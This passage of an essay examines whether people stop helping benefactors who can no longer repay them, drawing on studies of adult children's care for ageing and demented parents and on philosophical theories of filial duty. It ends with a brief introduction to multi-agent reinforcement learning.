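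Hobbes's version implies that the apprentice could be comfortable with her debt while the carpenter was plainly above her, but begin to resent it once she was his equal, even though neither the benefit nor his behaviour had changed. This fits Chen and Saxe's finding that a favour creates an expectation of return mainly between equals, since only someone who expects to make a return can be troubled by being unable to.

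The evidence for resentment is mostly indirect. In *No good deed goes unpunished*, Raihani and Power review cases in which exceptionally generous people lose their good reputation, or in which others shun or punish them. They add that people often hide or play down their generosity as a result. But this hostility could equally come from the people who received the help or from onlookers whom the generous person has made to look stingy.

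Chen and colleagues describe four workplace studies of recipients, in which unrequested help from a colleague threatened recipients' view of themselves. Recipients were less willing to accept such help and thought less well of the helper's performance and of the relationship. This supports the idea that help can cause ill will, but it goes against Hobbes on one point, because the effect was stronger when the helper outranked the recipient. Hobbes might answer that a senior job title does not make us accept someone as our superior.

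People do seem to avoid being indebted. In the survey that accompanied the shock experiments, participants recalled times when they had turned down help and imagined how they would have felt if they had accepted. They were more likely to have refused when they imagined more guilt and obligation, and less likely when they imagined more gratitude. *Beneficiary or Benefactor* likewise describes the helpfulness that follows receiving a benefit as often short-lived and complicated by mixed feelings, but neither finding shows that recipients hate their benefactors.

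The study of hospital patients comes closest to testing how people respond to benefits they can't repay, since a $49 gift is a small return for cancer treatment. If such benefits caused hatred, the most seriously ill patients should have given least, but they gave most, at least at first. Their giving then fell steeply, which might reflect a wish to stop thinking about the debt, but could also reflect medical bills or the end of treatment. Patients are also unlikely to feel the rivalry Hobbes had in mind toward a hospital system, because few think of it as an equal.

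There is therefore some evidence that large debts are uncomfortable and that people sometimes avoid or belittle those they owe, but very little that they usually come to hate them. If resentment comes from being unable to repay, it should ease when the benefactor grows weak and needs things the recipient can provide, although neither writer drew this implication from the claim. For example, an apprentice who could never do anything for a proud and prosperous carpenter can drive him to hospital once he is weak.

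## Ageing parents and their adult children

Most people receive their largest benefits from their parents. Parents feed and house a child for about twenty years, often lend money and look after grandchildren later, and may live until they can no longer give much help in return. The typing task lasted minutes and the hospital study covered a few months, but researchers have followed some families for half a century. However, researchers can't randomly assign parents' generosity or frailty, so the evidence from these families is harder to interpret.

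### When parents start to receive more than they give

*The Effects of Ageing on Intergenerational Support Exchange* (Kalmijn, 2018) found that parents in the Netherlands begin to receive more help than they give at about age 75 or 76. Kalmijn used a national survey that questioned people up to four times, four years apart, and covered 8,981 pairs of parents and adult children. People reported how often they had recently given or received advice, practical help, help with housework and interest in each other's personal lives, and how often grandparents had looked after grandchildren. To add these together, Kalmijn weighted each kind of help by how much contact usually went with it. He tracked how the balance within each pair shifted as the parent aged.

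Slightly more than half of the shift in the balance of help came from parents giving less, and the rest from children giving more. Parents' reports put the age at which they began to receive more than they gave at 78, while children's reports put it just before 74, because people tend to overstate what they give and understate what they get. According to the children, their help grew more than twice as fast when a parent was 85 as when the parent was 70.

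An adult child who repays help only to get more of it should instead give less as the parent's help loses value. But an 85-year-old also needs more help than a 70-year-old, and Kalmijn aimed to describe the effect of age, not explain it. He also left out money, which parents can still give when they are too weak to babysit, and can leave to their children when they die. Many parents who had come to receive more time and effort than they gave could therefore still give something back.

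Few of the parents in the survey thought they received more than they gave. Kalmijn suggests that some of them were counting what they had done for their children in the past. Grown children often count it too. He cites a German survey in which 78% agreed that their parents had done so much for them that they would like to give some of it back. Agreeing with such a statement takes no effort, so we need to know whether the children who received more do more for their parents.

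### What a parent's frailty should change

*Reciprocity in Parent–Child Relations Over the Adult Life Course* (Silverstein, Conroy and colleagues, 2002) compares three explanations of why grown children support their parents. The first treats parents' early help as an investment that earns a return. The second treats it as insurance, with children providing support if the parent becomes frail or lives a long time. The third is altruism, in which children respond to a parent's need regardless of what the parent gave them.

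The explanations lead to different predictions about how much a daughter will help a mother who falls ill. This table shows how her hours would vary if each explanation were the only true one. All the figures are invented, including the 2 hours a week she spends helping a healthy mother who gave her little.

| | Healthy mother who gave little | Healthy mother who gave a lot | Frail mother who gave little | Frail mother who gave a lot |
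|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on investment | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Insurance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Altruism | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

A daughter may have several motives at once, in which case their effects would add up. If she also hopes for an inheritance, the hours she spends on care would depend on how much her mother can still leave and whether her mother might leave it to somebody else. Her mother's frailty would make no difference in itself, although nursing bills could use up the estate.

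The terms "investment" and "insurance" describe the parent's calculations. A daughter who received money thirty years ago already has the benefit and could keep it without giving anything back. If she does more for her frail mother because of that money, she isn't doing it to get something more from her mother. She may be grateful, feel indebted, or fear what her relatives would say.

### Following the same families since 1971

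Silverstein and colleagues tested these explanations with the Longitudinal Study of Generations, a survey of families that the University of Southern California has run for decades. They studied 501 people who took part in 1971, as adolescents or young adults, and still had a living parent in 1985. In 1971, these people reported how much affection, money and other practical support their parents gave them, and how much time they spent together. The researchers then examined how much support they gave their mothers and fathers between 1985 and 1997.

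Children who had shared more activities with their parents in 1971 gave more support on average, which looks like a return on an investment. Those who had received more money increased their support faster over time, as we would expect if the money had insured the parents against a long old age. Early affection led to more support for mothers in poor health. This last result is the most relevant here, because a mother's past affection counted for more once she was less able to do things for her child. Silverstein and colleagues suggest that people see mothers as having a stronger moral claim than fathers.

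Support also rose over time among children who had received none of these things in 1971, which the researchers take as evidence of altruism. But their parents had presumably fed and clothed them for years. A study of this kind has no group whose parents gave them nothing, so some of the apparent altruism could be repayment for an ordinary childhood.

Silverstein, Lakomý and colleagues (2025), in *Social exchange in intergenerational relationships over the family life course*, continued this work with 470 children of the baby-boom generation. They drew 1,324 observations of child-mother pairs from five waves of the same survey, from 1997 to 2021–22. To predict how much support a mother received, they looked at what she had given earlier, whether she intended to leave a bequest, and whether she had helped her own parents.

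Children who had received money from their parents gave their mothers more practical help and more emotional support. A given amount of money was associated with more additional practical help when the mother was more vulnerable, as the insurance explanation predicts. The researchers found little evidence that children helped in order to earn a bequest. The insurance effect was mostly limited to money, so a mother who had spent years looking after her grandchildren could not count on similar help in return.

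Mothers who had helped their own parents received more emotional support from their children. The children had not benefited from that help, so their support wasn't repayment in the usual sense. They may have learned from their mothers' example. Similarly, parents in Baker and Jacobsen's model instil a taste for giving in their children while the parents are still strong.

These effects lasted far longer than the gratitude of the hospital patients, whose donations fell within months. But a hospital visit is a single episode, whereas a mother's continued presence keeps reminding her child of what she did. The gifts of money may also have come from families that were already closer, or from parents who had more left to give.

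### The point at which help becomes necessary

A study that averages over many years can miss what happens when a parent first becomes frail. *Dynamics of Family Exchanges* (2025) examines that point using 1998 to 2018 data from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. Once a parent began to have health limitations, children were more likely to help if the parent had earlier shared a home with them or given them money. They were not more likely to help if the parent had looked after grandchildren or named them in a will.

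In more recent cohorts, even a shared home and gifts of money did not predict help. The sense of obligation may be weakening, but there are other possible explanations. If more grown children now live with their parents because they can't afford to leave, those who share a home may be the ones with the least to spare. Timing may matter too, since parents in recent cohorts entered the analysis only if their health declined by 2018, when many were still fairly young. Their children may have expected them to recover, or had small children to look after.

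A shared home also makes it hard to tell how far adult children are repaying their parents for taking them in, and how far they help because they are already in the house. Rodrigues, Filipovič Hrast and colleagues (2022), in *Life Course Pathways Into Intergenerational Caregiving*, interviewed 76 pairs of older people and their main family carers in Austria and Slovenia. Some carers had moved back in with their parents after a divorce because they had little money, and became the obvious person to help when the need arose. Others took on the role because they had just retired, had only a weak tie to the job market, or had siblings who were unavailable. A long history of mutual help was another route into caring, which the researchers added to their original framework because it was central to so many of the families' accounts.

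Habit is a strong alternative to repayment as an explanation for why adult children care for their parents. Bui, Kim and Fingerman (2022), in *Intergenerational Support Exchanges and Older Parents' Care Receipt and Expectations*, compared children within the same family, using 190 parents aged about 80 on average and their 709 children. Parents with limitations were more likely to receive care from the children who had been giving them practical help five years earlier. Parents who were still well expected future care both from children who had been helping them and from those whose own children they had looked after. If *Dynamics of Family Exchanges* is right that looking after grandchildren makes no difference, some of these parents will not receive the care they expect.

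Hunt (2025), in *Sharing the caring?*, gives an idea of how strong habit is. He also used the Health and Retirement Study, and counted a parent as sick if the parent had difficulty with any everyday task on a standard list. Children who had given care in the previous wave, two years before, were about 34 percentage points more likely to be giving it now than otherwise similar children. Living within ten miles added about 12 points. The effect of earlier care is very large, given that only 11% of the children of sick parents gave any care in an average wave. Some of this effect may be due to gratitude, because a lasting motive would lead children to give care in both waves.

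Many of these parents had only mild difficulties or a spouse to help them, and one child's care can make another's unnecessary, so the 11% may understate how many children are willing to repay their parents. Hunt finds that daughters provide nearly three times as many hours of care as sons. A sick parent without a spouse receives about 32 hours a month from daughters and 12 from sons. According to his model of how siblings decide, the gap would be 31% smaller if each child assumed that the others would never help. Sons in particular help less because they expect someone else to step in. So a son who provides no care may be as grateful as a sister who does, if he is relying on her to provide it.

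### Comparing people with themselves

Most of this evidence comes from comparing children who received a lot from their parents with children who received little. Those who received a lot may differ in ways that would have made them more helpful anyway. Some families, for example, are warm, live close together and do a great deal for each other, so generous parents will have helpful children even if nobody is repaying anything.

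One way to address this is to follow the same people over time and see whether they do more for a parent after the parent has done more for them. Hämäläinen, Tanskanen and colleagues did this in *Short-term reciprocity between adult children and parents* (2020), using a German survey that questioned people aged 25 to 45 roughly every two years between 2009 and 2016. They looked at four kinds of help: emotional support, practical help, money and personal care. They ran 64 statistical models, one for each combination of help received, help given and parent-child pairing (mother or father with son or daughter).

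Hämäläinen and Arpino found reciprocity in three of the 64 models in *Is support between parents and adult children reciprocal?* (2020). When sons received more emotional support from their mother or father, for instance, they later gave that parent money more often. In seven other models, people who had received more help gave less afterwards. About three of the 64 results would be significant by chance at the usual 5% level, and all ten effects were very small. Comparisons between different people in the same data had shown mostly positive links between support received and support given, so much of the apparent reciprocity probably came from differences between families.

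The German study gives reason for caution about the American results, but it doesn't overturn them. The German parents were about 60 on average, and most would have needed little from their children. Hämäläinen and Arpino point out that children might repay them later, when they need more help. The method would also miss any debt built up in childhood, because such a debt hardly changes between interviews. A son who feels he owes his mother a great deal for raising him may not feel more obliged because she rang him more often this year.

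The German study is fairly strong evidence against a running exchange in which children return each recent favour. This makes it less likely that grown children help their parents on anything like a tit-for-tat basis, and removes one reason to expect them to stop when a parent can no longer reciprocate.

Researchers can instead compare siblings, because they share parents and a family culture. But parents don't distribute their help at random either. They may give more to a favourite child who would have looked after them in any case, which would exaggerate repayment. Or they may give more to a child who is struggling and has little time or money to give back, which would hide repayment.

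### Hope of an inheritance

A parent too weak to do anything for her children may still own a house. Bernheim, Shleifer and Summers (1985) argue in *The Strategic Bequest Motive* that parents use such wealth to influence their children, by keeping it in a form they can bequeath and making each child's share depend on how that child behaves.

Suppose a widow with two sons owns a $300,000 house and would ordinarily leave each of them half. If she lets them know that she will cut out a son who neglects her, that son stands to lose $150,000 to his brother. However little he cares for her, he should keep visiting as long as he would rather visit than lose the money. The threat is weaker with an only son, because she would have to leave the house to someone who presumably matters less to her. She also needs to keep the house until she dies. If she signs it over at 70, she depends on her sons' good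 will from then on. A pension gives her no hold over them, because it stops when she dies.

On this account, frailty barely reduces what a parent can give back, since a bedridden woman can change her will as easily as a healthy one. Bernheim and colleagues tested the idea with a survey of retired Americans. They found that children visited and telephoned more often when their parents had more wealth to leave, and concluded that people often use bequests to pay for their children's services.

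Perozek (1998), in *A Reexamination of the Strategic Bequest Motive*, retested the link between parents' wealth and their children's attention using fuller information about the children and their families, and found that it was not robust. Wealthy parents differ from poor ones in many ways that could lead their children to visit. For example, their children may be able to afford the journey or may have had happier childhoods.

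The way parents divide their estates also fits the theory badly. The World Economic Forum (2015) explains that economists have proposed several theories of bequests, including exchange for services and altruism towards the children who need the money most. All of them predict that parents will leave their children unequal amounts, but parents generally divide their estates equally. This could be because the threat of a smaller bequest worked and never had to be carried out, but then brothers and sisters should give similar amounts of care, and in Hunt's figures they don't.

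There is some evidence that parents reward the children who look after them. Groneck (2017), in *Bequests and informal long-term care*, used interviews from the Health and Retirement Study that record what happened after a participant's death. Children who had cared for a parent were more likely to inherit and inherited more, and those who had done more than their siblings received a larger share of the estate. This held only where the parent had left a written will, which Groneck interprets as a contract between parent and child. In an earlier version, Groneck and Krehl (2014) also found that better-off children were more likely to inherit, whereas an altruistic parent should favour the poorer ones.

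Hunt, using the same survey, found little sign that most children who care for a parent receive substantial compensation, either in bequests or in gifts during the parent's lifetime. Both findings could be true if a minority of parents reward a carer generously and the rest treat their children alike.

Even a clear reward would not tell us why the child gave care. A mother might change her will in her last year because she is touched by what her daughter has done, even if the daughter never expected it. The mother is then repaying a benefactor whose future help is worth almost nothing to her. To show that children care for their parents in order to inherit, we need evidence that the prospect of a bequest comes before the care and changes what they do. Silverstein and colleagues looked for this in their 2025 study of mothers and found little. *Dynamics of Family Exchanges* found no link between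 help and being in the will, although a child whose place in the will is secure may see no need to earn it.

Across ordinary families, hope of an inheritance seems to explain only a small part of the care that frail parents receive. Some children surely care for their parents with the estate in mind. On a family farm, for example, the son who stays to look after his father may be the one who takes over the land.

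### Caring for someone with dementia

Dementia comes closer than ordinary frailty to ending a parent's ability to give anything back. It gets steadily worse, sometimes over more than ten years, so a daughter can be sure her mother won't recover. Her mother may no longer know who is helping her, and will eventually lose the legal capacity to change her will. She can't thank her daughter, recommend her to anyone or complain about her.

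People who care for a relative with dementia often say they are giving something back. *Motivations for being informal carers of people living with dementia* (Greenwood and Smith, 2019) reviewed 26 interview studies with a total of 761 carers, mostly husbands, wives and grown children. The carers usually gave several reasons, including love, duty, reciprocity and filial piety (the duty to honour and look after one's parents). Men and women gave much the same reasons, as did spouses and children, and the reasons differed less between cultures than researchers had often assumed.

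Few of the studies counted how often carers gave each reason. In one that did, with 280 husbands and wives in several European countries, 39% cited duty, 16% continued companionship, 16% the satisfaction of doing the job well, and 12% returning past care. So reciprocity may be a common theme without being the main reason for many people. Greenwood and Smith also warn against assuming that the reason people mention most is the one that matters most to them. Carers may say "love" or "duty" because these are acceptable answers, and few would readily admit wanting to save the cost of a nursing home.

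Individual accounts show what people mean by giving back better than the counts do. In *Using ethics of care as the theoretical lens to understand lived experiences*, a carer called Elizabeth says she cannot quit because the older woman she looks after used to wash her clothes and clean up after her when she was small. The woman did this without gloves, so Elizabeth will not wear gloves either. She is repaying a particular act in the same form, which she can do because the older woman now needs care.

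For *Cultural variability in dementia caregiver motivations*, Lazaar, Flurij and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 carers in the Netherlands, nine of whom were looking after someone with a migration background. Nearly all of them mentioned care they had received from the person in the past. Some grown children felt they could never repay it. One recalled that when his own child was in hospital, his mother, whose dementia was not yet noticeable, had urged him to stay strong.

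Tacitus and Hobbes thought that debts of this size breed hatred, but these carers responded by doing more. Lazaar and colleagues worry that such a debt may drive people to exhaustion because no amount of care seems enough to repay it. Hobbes would partly have predicted the carers' response, since his claim was about debts to equals and few people think they were their mother's equal as children. However, anyone whom the debt had driven away would not have been available to interview.

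Some carers had no such debt. One woman was looking after her father-in-law, who had lived in China until he developed dementia. Their relationship had been difficult, but she explained that he could do nothing without her and that he was her son's grandfather. In a Japanese study that Greenwood and Smith include, daughters-in-law felt that they were repaying their husbands' parents on their husbands' behalf. So people may give the same care without having received the original benefit themselves. When a daughter looks after the mother who raised her, we can't tell how much of that care she would have given an equally helpless relative who had never done anything for her.

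Carers may also get more back than it seems. Fyrand (2010), in *Reciprocity*, describes two ways carers of confused patients adjust their idea of a fair exchange. In "waived" reciprocity, they stop expecting any return soon, or at all. In "constructed" reciprocity, which is more common after a long relationship, they interpret the patient's gestures and expressions as a response, so a squeeze of the hand can count as thanks whether or not the patient meant it. Carers who rely on constructed reciprocity can still lose this return as the disease advances. In a two-year Dutch study of 53 husbands and wives that Fyrand reviews, apathy and withdrawal damaged the relationship more than any other change in the patient's behaviour.

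Other people can reward or punish the carer even when the patient can't. In *'My wife is my doctor at home'*, family carers of seriously ill men in Ghana talked about returning a father's love and sacrifices. They also said that society disapproves of people who neglect the sick, that neglect is punished in the next life, and that they hoped their own children would look after them in turn. This hope is a kind of instrumental reciprocity through the next generation. A man who nurses his father in front of his children may be encouraging them to care for him later, and that motive doesn't depend on his father being able to give anything back.

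It is unclear whether people who were close to a parent before the dementia go on caring for longer. The carers in the Dutch interviews thought that closeness mattered, but they were looking back after years of illness, when people may remember the relationship as better or worse than it was. Only four of the 26 studies that Greenwood and Smith reviewed followed carers over time, and these contained little about changes in motive. One, with six husbands and wives, reported that their sense of duty and responsibility grew. The best evidence comes from the 2002 study by Silverstein and colleagues, which recorded affection in 1971, long before the mothers' health declined. But it covered poor health in general rather than dementia specifically, and a mother with bad hips can still show that she is pleased to see her child.

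Findings about ageing parents and their children may not apply to benefactors outside the family. In the studies that Fyrand reviews, older people's ties with close relatives usually survived a long period of one-sided help, partly because both sides remembered earlier years when the help had gone the other way. Friendships were more likely to lapse. Older women were often reluctant to accept help from friends, so a friendship may end because the person who needs help withdraws, even if the other would gladly have kept helping.

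Interviews with carers seldom include people who have stopped helping or visiting, but the Dutch study contains a second-hand account of one. A carer recalled asking her mother-in-law why she didn't visit a friend with dementia. Her mother-in-law replied, without any shame, that the friend "had nothing left to offer."

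## Theories of what grown children owe their parents

The woman who stopped visiting her friend with dementia thought she had no reason to go, and many people would agree. In a 2015 survey by the Alzheimer's Society in Britain, 42% of respondents saw no purpose in keeping up contact with someone who could no longer recognise them. Philosophers who write about filial obligation, or what grown children owe their parents, ask what reason children have to help and whether that reason can end. The answer doesn't depend on how much children feel or how much care they give.

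In *Filial duty*, Simon Keller (2009) calls grown children's duties to their parents special because we do not have them to people generally. You might have to take a sick parent into your home, but you don't have to do it for just anyone. Keller finds explanations based on debt, gratitude and friendship unsatisfactory, and proposes a fourth based on what he calls special goods.

Suppose Margaret brought up her son Daniel with love and made considerable sacrifices for him. She now has advanced dementia, lives in a nursing home and doesn't know who he is. In a second version, they had also quarrelled and stopped speaking ten years before she fell ill. In a third, she fed and housed him as a child but beat him and showed him little affection.

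### Repaying the cost of a childhood

Um (2019), in *The Virtues of Intimate Relationships*, quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone as an explicit supporter of the debt theory. Blackstone held that parents who protected us as infants are entitled to our protection when they are infirm, and that those who fed and educated us should have our support if they need it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* describes a stricter version, in which the debt does not depend on the parent's need. A child owes whatever the parent invested in him, as a borrower owes a bank, unless the parent releases him from the debt.

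On the strict version, Margaret's dementia doesn't change what Daniel owes her, since falling ill doesn't cancel other people's debts to you. The quarrel doesn't change it either. Even in the third version of the case, he owes her for his food and lodging, though he might deduct something for the beatings. His duty ends when he has repaid her in full or she releases him, and she can no longer understand what releasing him would mean. If she died first, the debt would presumably pass to her estate, so if Daniel were her only heir, he would owe it to himself.

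The usual objection is that upbringings don't create debts of a definite size. Robert Goodin pointed out that nobody thinks a person whose parents supported him until he was 21 owes them a sixth more than one who left home at 18. A sickly, difficult child also doesn't grow up to owe more than an easy one. A defender of the theory can reply that reciprocity within a family never meant returning equal amounts. Margaret gave what she could when Daniel needed it, so he should now do the same for her. That principle is much more attractive, but it bases what Daniel owes on her need and his ability rather than on how much he received, so it has little in common with repaying a loan.

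Claudia Mills summarises two further objections in *Duties to Aging Parents*. The first is that parents have a duty to look after their children, and we don't owe people repayment for doing their duty. The second is that when parents do more than their duty, young children have no say in accepting it. Mark Wicclair answered the second objection with a story of twins whose parents sent both to expensive violin lessons. The twin who loved the lessons can't excuse herself by saying she never asked for them, but the twin who went against her will has a reasonable complaint. Daniel, who was glad of his childhood, is like the first twin.

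Jan Narveson argues that grown children should repay their parents because repayment makes raising children a sensible investment and so encourages parents to do it. This argument applies especially to parents who can do nothing more for their children. If children commonly abandoned such parents, people thinking of having children would have less reason to make sacrifices for them.

### A friendship that one person can't remember

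Jane English, in *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* (1979, reprinted 1992), answers "nothing." She agrees that grown children ought to do many things for their parents, but thinks "owe" is the wrong word for them. Parents' voluntary sacrifices tend to create love or friendship, and the children's duties are those of friends.

*Why You Should Be Nice To Your Parents* (Welch, 2012) retells the example that shows English's distinction most clearly. Max asks his neighbour Nina to take in his mail while he is on holiday. When she does, she has done him a favour and he owes her one. If Nina also mows his lawn without being asked, Max ought to mow hers when she goes away, but he isn't paying off a debt. Friends give what they can and accept what they need without keeping accounts. On English's view, what Daniel ought to do depends on his and Margaret's needs, abilities and resources, and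 on how far they still have a friendship.

It is hard to say whether they still have one. He can be fond of her and act as a friend, but she can't knowingly do either in return. Mills, whose account also rests on the relationship between parent and child, thinks we can't be obliged to have a relationship with someone who can't have one with us. She allows that a child may go on loving a parent who doesn't recognise him, but sees little point in his spending much time with her.

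The second version of the story is easier for English to explain, because the friendship ended ten years ago and, in her view, its duties ended with it. Keller thinks this excuses children far too easily. People often drift away from friends without doing wrong, but a man can't excuse himself from looking after his parents by saying that they drifted apart. Nicholas Dixon tried to repair the theory by arguing that some duties remain after a deep friendship ends, because treating a former close friend as a stranger shows disrespect for the friendship.

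Um doubts that this is enough. Residual duties fade with time, and we don't usually think we must pay for a former friend's medical treatment. If Daniel ought to pay for Margaret's after a long estrangement, the most likely reason is what she once did for him. Dixon's idea seems to me to work better for the first version than for the one he designed it for, because in the first neither Daniel nor Margaret chose to end their relationship.

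The friendship theory's answer is most convincing in the third version, in which Daniel's mother beat him. The two were never friends, so he has no duties of friendship to her.

### Gratitude for good will

The gratitude theory bases a grown child's duties on what the parent did in the past. Fred Berger, whose account the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, treats gratitude as a response to good will. Daniel therefore still has reason to be grateful despite Margaret's illness and the quarrel, just as the apprentice does despite the carpenter's bad hands. In the third version, Daniel owes her nothing for what she did to keep up appearances, but he may owe her something for any real kindness among the cruelty.

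The objection that parents only do their duty is weaker here than against the debt theory because, as Jeffrey Blustein replies, parents can do their duty out of love. Um objects that Daniel would then be grateful for the love, which goes beyond what duty required, so Blustein hasn't shown that we owe thanks for duty alone. That criticism is fair, but Daniel has something to be grateful for either way.

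Keller's main objection concerns sacrifice. Two friends help you move house. One enjoys packing and had nothing else to do, while the other hates it and cancelled an important meeting to come. Keller thinks you owe the second more gratitude. By the same reasoning, Daniel would owe Margaret less if she had been rich and enjoyed every minute of raising him, which seems wrong. A defender can reply that sacrifice is only one sign of good will, and the friend who likes packing may wish you just as well. Berger also denies that expressions of gratitude must be proportional to the benefit.

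Brynn Welch thinks the gratitude theory survives Keller's objections but leaves open what grown children should do. Gratitude could require paying for an expensive nursing home, bringing flowers or only feeling grateful. This is a serious problem for Daniel, who can't usefully thank Margaret because she has forgotten what she did for him. A sensible answer is that gratitude should take account of what the benefactor needs now. People with severe dementia are especially prone to loneliness, so Margaret probably needs company more than flowers.

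In *A Theory of Filial Obligations*, Welch (2012) builds this answer into her own theory, in which children express gratitude for what their parents gave them by meeting their parents' needs. This duty can be very demanding. If Daniel can't afford Margaret's care but could take a better-paid job, he may have to take it, as long as he keeps control over the general shape of his life. Welch limits the duty to what is compatible with mutual respect, so a parent who raised a child purely as a means to her own ends isn't owed it.

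### Goods that only a child can give

On Keller's own theory, a child ought to give a parent a special good if the parent needs it, the child can provide it, and the parent has given or still gives the child special goods. A special good is one that a person can get from nobody else, or almost nobody. Anyone can keep Margaret company at Christmas, but only Daniel can give her her son's company. Medical care is normally a generic good, which many people could supply. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats long-term care as a special good in a country where only the family will provide it, so a public nursing home may reduce what Daniel has to do.

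Advanced dementia threatens the first condition. If Margaret can't tell her son from a pleasant stranger, his visit may be worth no more to her than the stranger's. But he knows which songs she likes and when she prefers silence, and she may have got used to his face without knowing he is her son. Before she fell ill, she may also have wanted him to keep visiting, a wish only he can fulfil.

A visit can do good even if it is forgotten. In 2014 Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel reported that people with Alzheimer's disease kept feeling happy or sad after they had forgotten the film clips that caused the feeling. Some people with dementia find visitors frightening, though, and if Margaret is one of them, she may no longer need his company.

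The harder problem is that Keller places these duties within a "reciprocal relationship." Welch, whose criticism both Um and the encyclopedia report, asks what this means. If it requires only that both sides have benefited at some time, then a father who disowns his son for no good reason keeps his full claim on the son, which Keller wants to deny. If both must still be benefiting, Margaret loses her claim because she has become too ill to give anything. Welch thinks it would be callous of a child to reason that way. A third reading would excuse parents who can't contribute through no fault of their own, but she considers this ad hoc because it appeals to what a parent deserves without explaining why that should matter.

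I think the patch is better than Welch allows. Keller wrote that grown children's duties weaken or dissolve when parents choose to neglect their own duties or are to blame for the relationship's decline, so fault was already part of his theory. But including fault means that special goods can't explain everything, since the difference between Margaret and the disowning father is how each treated the child.

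In the estranged version, Daniel had no duty to give Margaret the good of his company while she refused to speak to him, because he couldn't give it. If dementia has made her forget the quarrel and she now enjoys his visits, all three of Keller's conditions may hold again. Oddly, her illness would then have revived his duty instead of ending it, unless her earlier refusal still counts.

| Basis of Daniel's duty | Margaret has dementia | They were also estranged | She treated him badly |
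|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | Lasts until he has repaid her | Lasts until he has repaid her | Lasts, perhaps less a deduction for harm |
| Friendship | Ends if a friendship needs two people who can take part | Ended with the friendship, or left a small residue | Never began |
| Gratitude | Lasts | Lasts | Covers only what she did out of good will |
| Special goods | Lasts while she needs something that only he can give | Shrinks if she was to blame | Shrinks or ends |

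A mother's inability to give anything back affects, in itself, what her grown child owes her only if that duty depends on a relationship in which both still take part.

### Benefits that nobody can fully return

Some older writers thought that a child's duty to his parents could never end. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a son may not disown his father, because nothing he does can adequately repay what he received, so he is "always the debtor." Aristotle adds that a father may disown his son, since a creditor can cancel a debt.

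Immanuel Kant gave a different reason in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). The benefactor was kind first, and no return can change that, however large. On this view, even a small benefit can never be fully repaid. Kant thought children owed their parents gratitude, but that parents could not charge them for their upbringing, because parents owed it to their children. He also thought that if a benefactor can no longer receive a return, the recipient should do as much for others. Margaret can still receive one, so Daniel couldn't yet meet his obligation by being kind to somebody else's mother.

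An obligation that nobody can complete need not require much at any one time, although some of the Dutch carers who felt unable to repay their parents were close to exhaustion. If a stranger pulls a man from a river, he can never thank her enough, but it doesn't follow that he must spend his life buying her presents.

In *On Benefits*, written in the first century AD, the Roman philosopher Seneca argued, against Aristotle, that children can give their parents more than they received. He cited sons who had carried their parents out of burning cities or away from an erupting volcano. He thought birth was worth little without everything that follows it.

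Seneca also held that we should return benefits for the sake of doing so. He thought a man who returns one favour while looking out for the next is ungrateful, even if he returns it in full. His example is someone who sits at a sick friend's bedside because the friend is about to make a will. Kant similarly denied that gratitude is a prudent way of encouraging more generosity, because that would use the benefactor as a means. By this standard, a benefactor's decline can't give a grateful person a reason to stop, though it can reveal that someone was never grateful.

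### Doing the right thing without the feeling

Daniel might visit his mother every week and pay all her bills, yet feel nothing for her. *Duty, Virtue, and Filial Love* (2023) argues that he would be missing something important but would not be breaking a duty, because we can't love at will. He may have a duty to try, perhaps by looking through old photographs and reminding himself of her good qualities, but trying to love her is not the same as loving her. Parents also strongly influence whether a child can love anybody. Even a devoted mother may spoil her son so badly that he grows up caring only for himself.

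The essay therefore treats love for one's parents as part of a virtue. A son who doesn't love a loving mother falls short as a son, although he may not be to blame. If she was cruel or indifferent, he has a good excuse. Confucius made a related point when he complained that people called it filial merely to feed their parents. He said they fed their dogs and horses too, and that without reverence he saw no difference between the two.

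### Affection and obedience

Reverence and affection are different motives, and psychologists have tried to measure them separately. In 2003 Kuang-Hui Yeh and Olwen Bedford, working in Taiwan, tested their dual filial piety model. Reciprocal filial piety means caring for parents out of affection and out of gratitude for one's upbringing. Authoritarian filial piety means putting aside one's own wishes to comply with those of one's parents, because parents rank higher and the role of a child demands it.

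Their questionnaire asks people how important they consider various behaviours. Being grateful to your parents for raising you counts towards the reciprocal score, while taking their advice even when you disagree and having a son to continue the family line count towards the authoritarian score. The scores are separate, so a person can be high on both or low on both.

Yeh and Bedford trace authoritarian piety partly to parents' physical, financial or social seniority. A parent who grows frail and poor loses the first two, so we might expect this form to weaken while the reciprocal form persists. In 2013, Yeh and three colleagues compared national samples from Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China, and people in all three places endorsed reciprocal piety more strongly than authoritarian piety. Researchers who use the model generally think that authoritarian piety has weakened as these societies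 have become less hierarchical, and that reciprocal piety has lasted better.

This fits the prediction, but it concerns the authority of parents in general. A man may have a formidable father in a society where fathers have lost much of their power, or the reverse. The questionnaire also records what people think children should do, and people can easily agree that children should be grateful. To learn what happens when a particular parent declines, researchers would have to give the same people the questionnaire before and after the parent's diagnosis and see which score fell.

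Authoritarian piety could last longer than its origins suggest. Joseph Kupfer argues that growing up under a parent's authority shapes a child's idea of himself and leaves habits of deference that persist into adulthood. A son of fifty may still find it hard to contradict a father who is now physically weaker than he is. But obedience needs instructions, and Margaret no longer gives any. Daniel could only follow those she gave him years ago, such as how she wanted to live or where she wanted to be buried.

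Role duties can continue even after a parent's death. In the Confucian tradition they include mourning and memorial ceremonies, for parents who can neither benefit in any ordinary way nor give anything in return. Um describes a 1998 study by Kyu-Taik Sung of people who had won the South Korean government's annual prize for filial piety. Showing respect, which includes holding memorial services, was the most common theme in their stories, and repaying a debt to their parents came third. Prize-winners are unusually devoted, so their stories don't show how common either motive is. They do suggest that one person can have both, which makes it hard to tell which motive keeps a child caring for an ailing parent.

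## Reinforcement-learning agents that learn to reciprocate

Motives are easier to tell apart in an artificial agent than in a grown child, because the designer chose what to reward the agent for and can remove a partner's ability to help by changing a line of code.

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called a reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns observations into actions. A learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn at once in a shared environment, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do.

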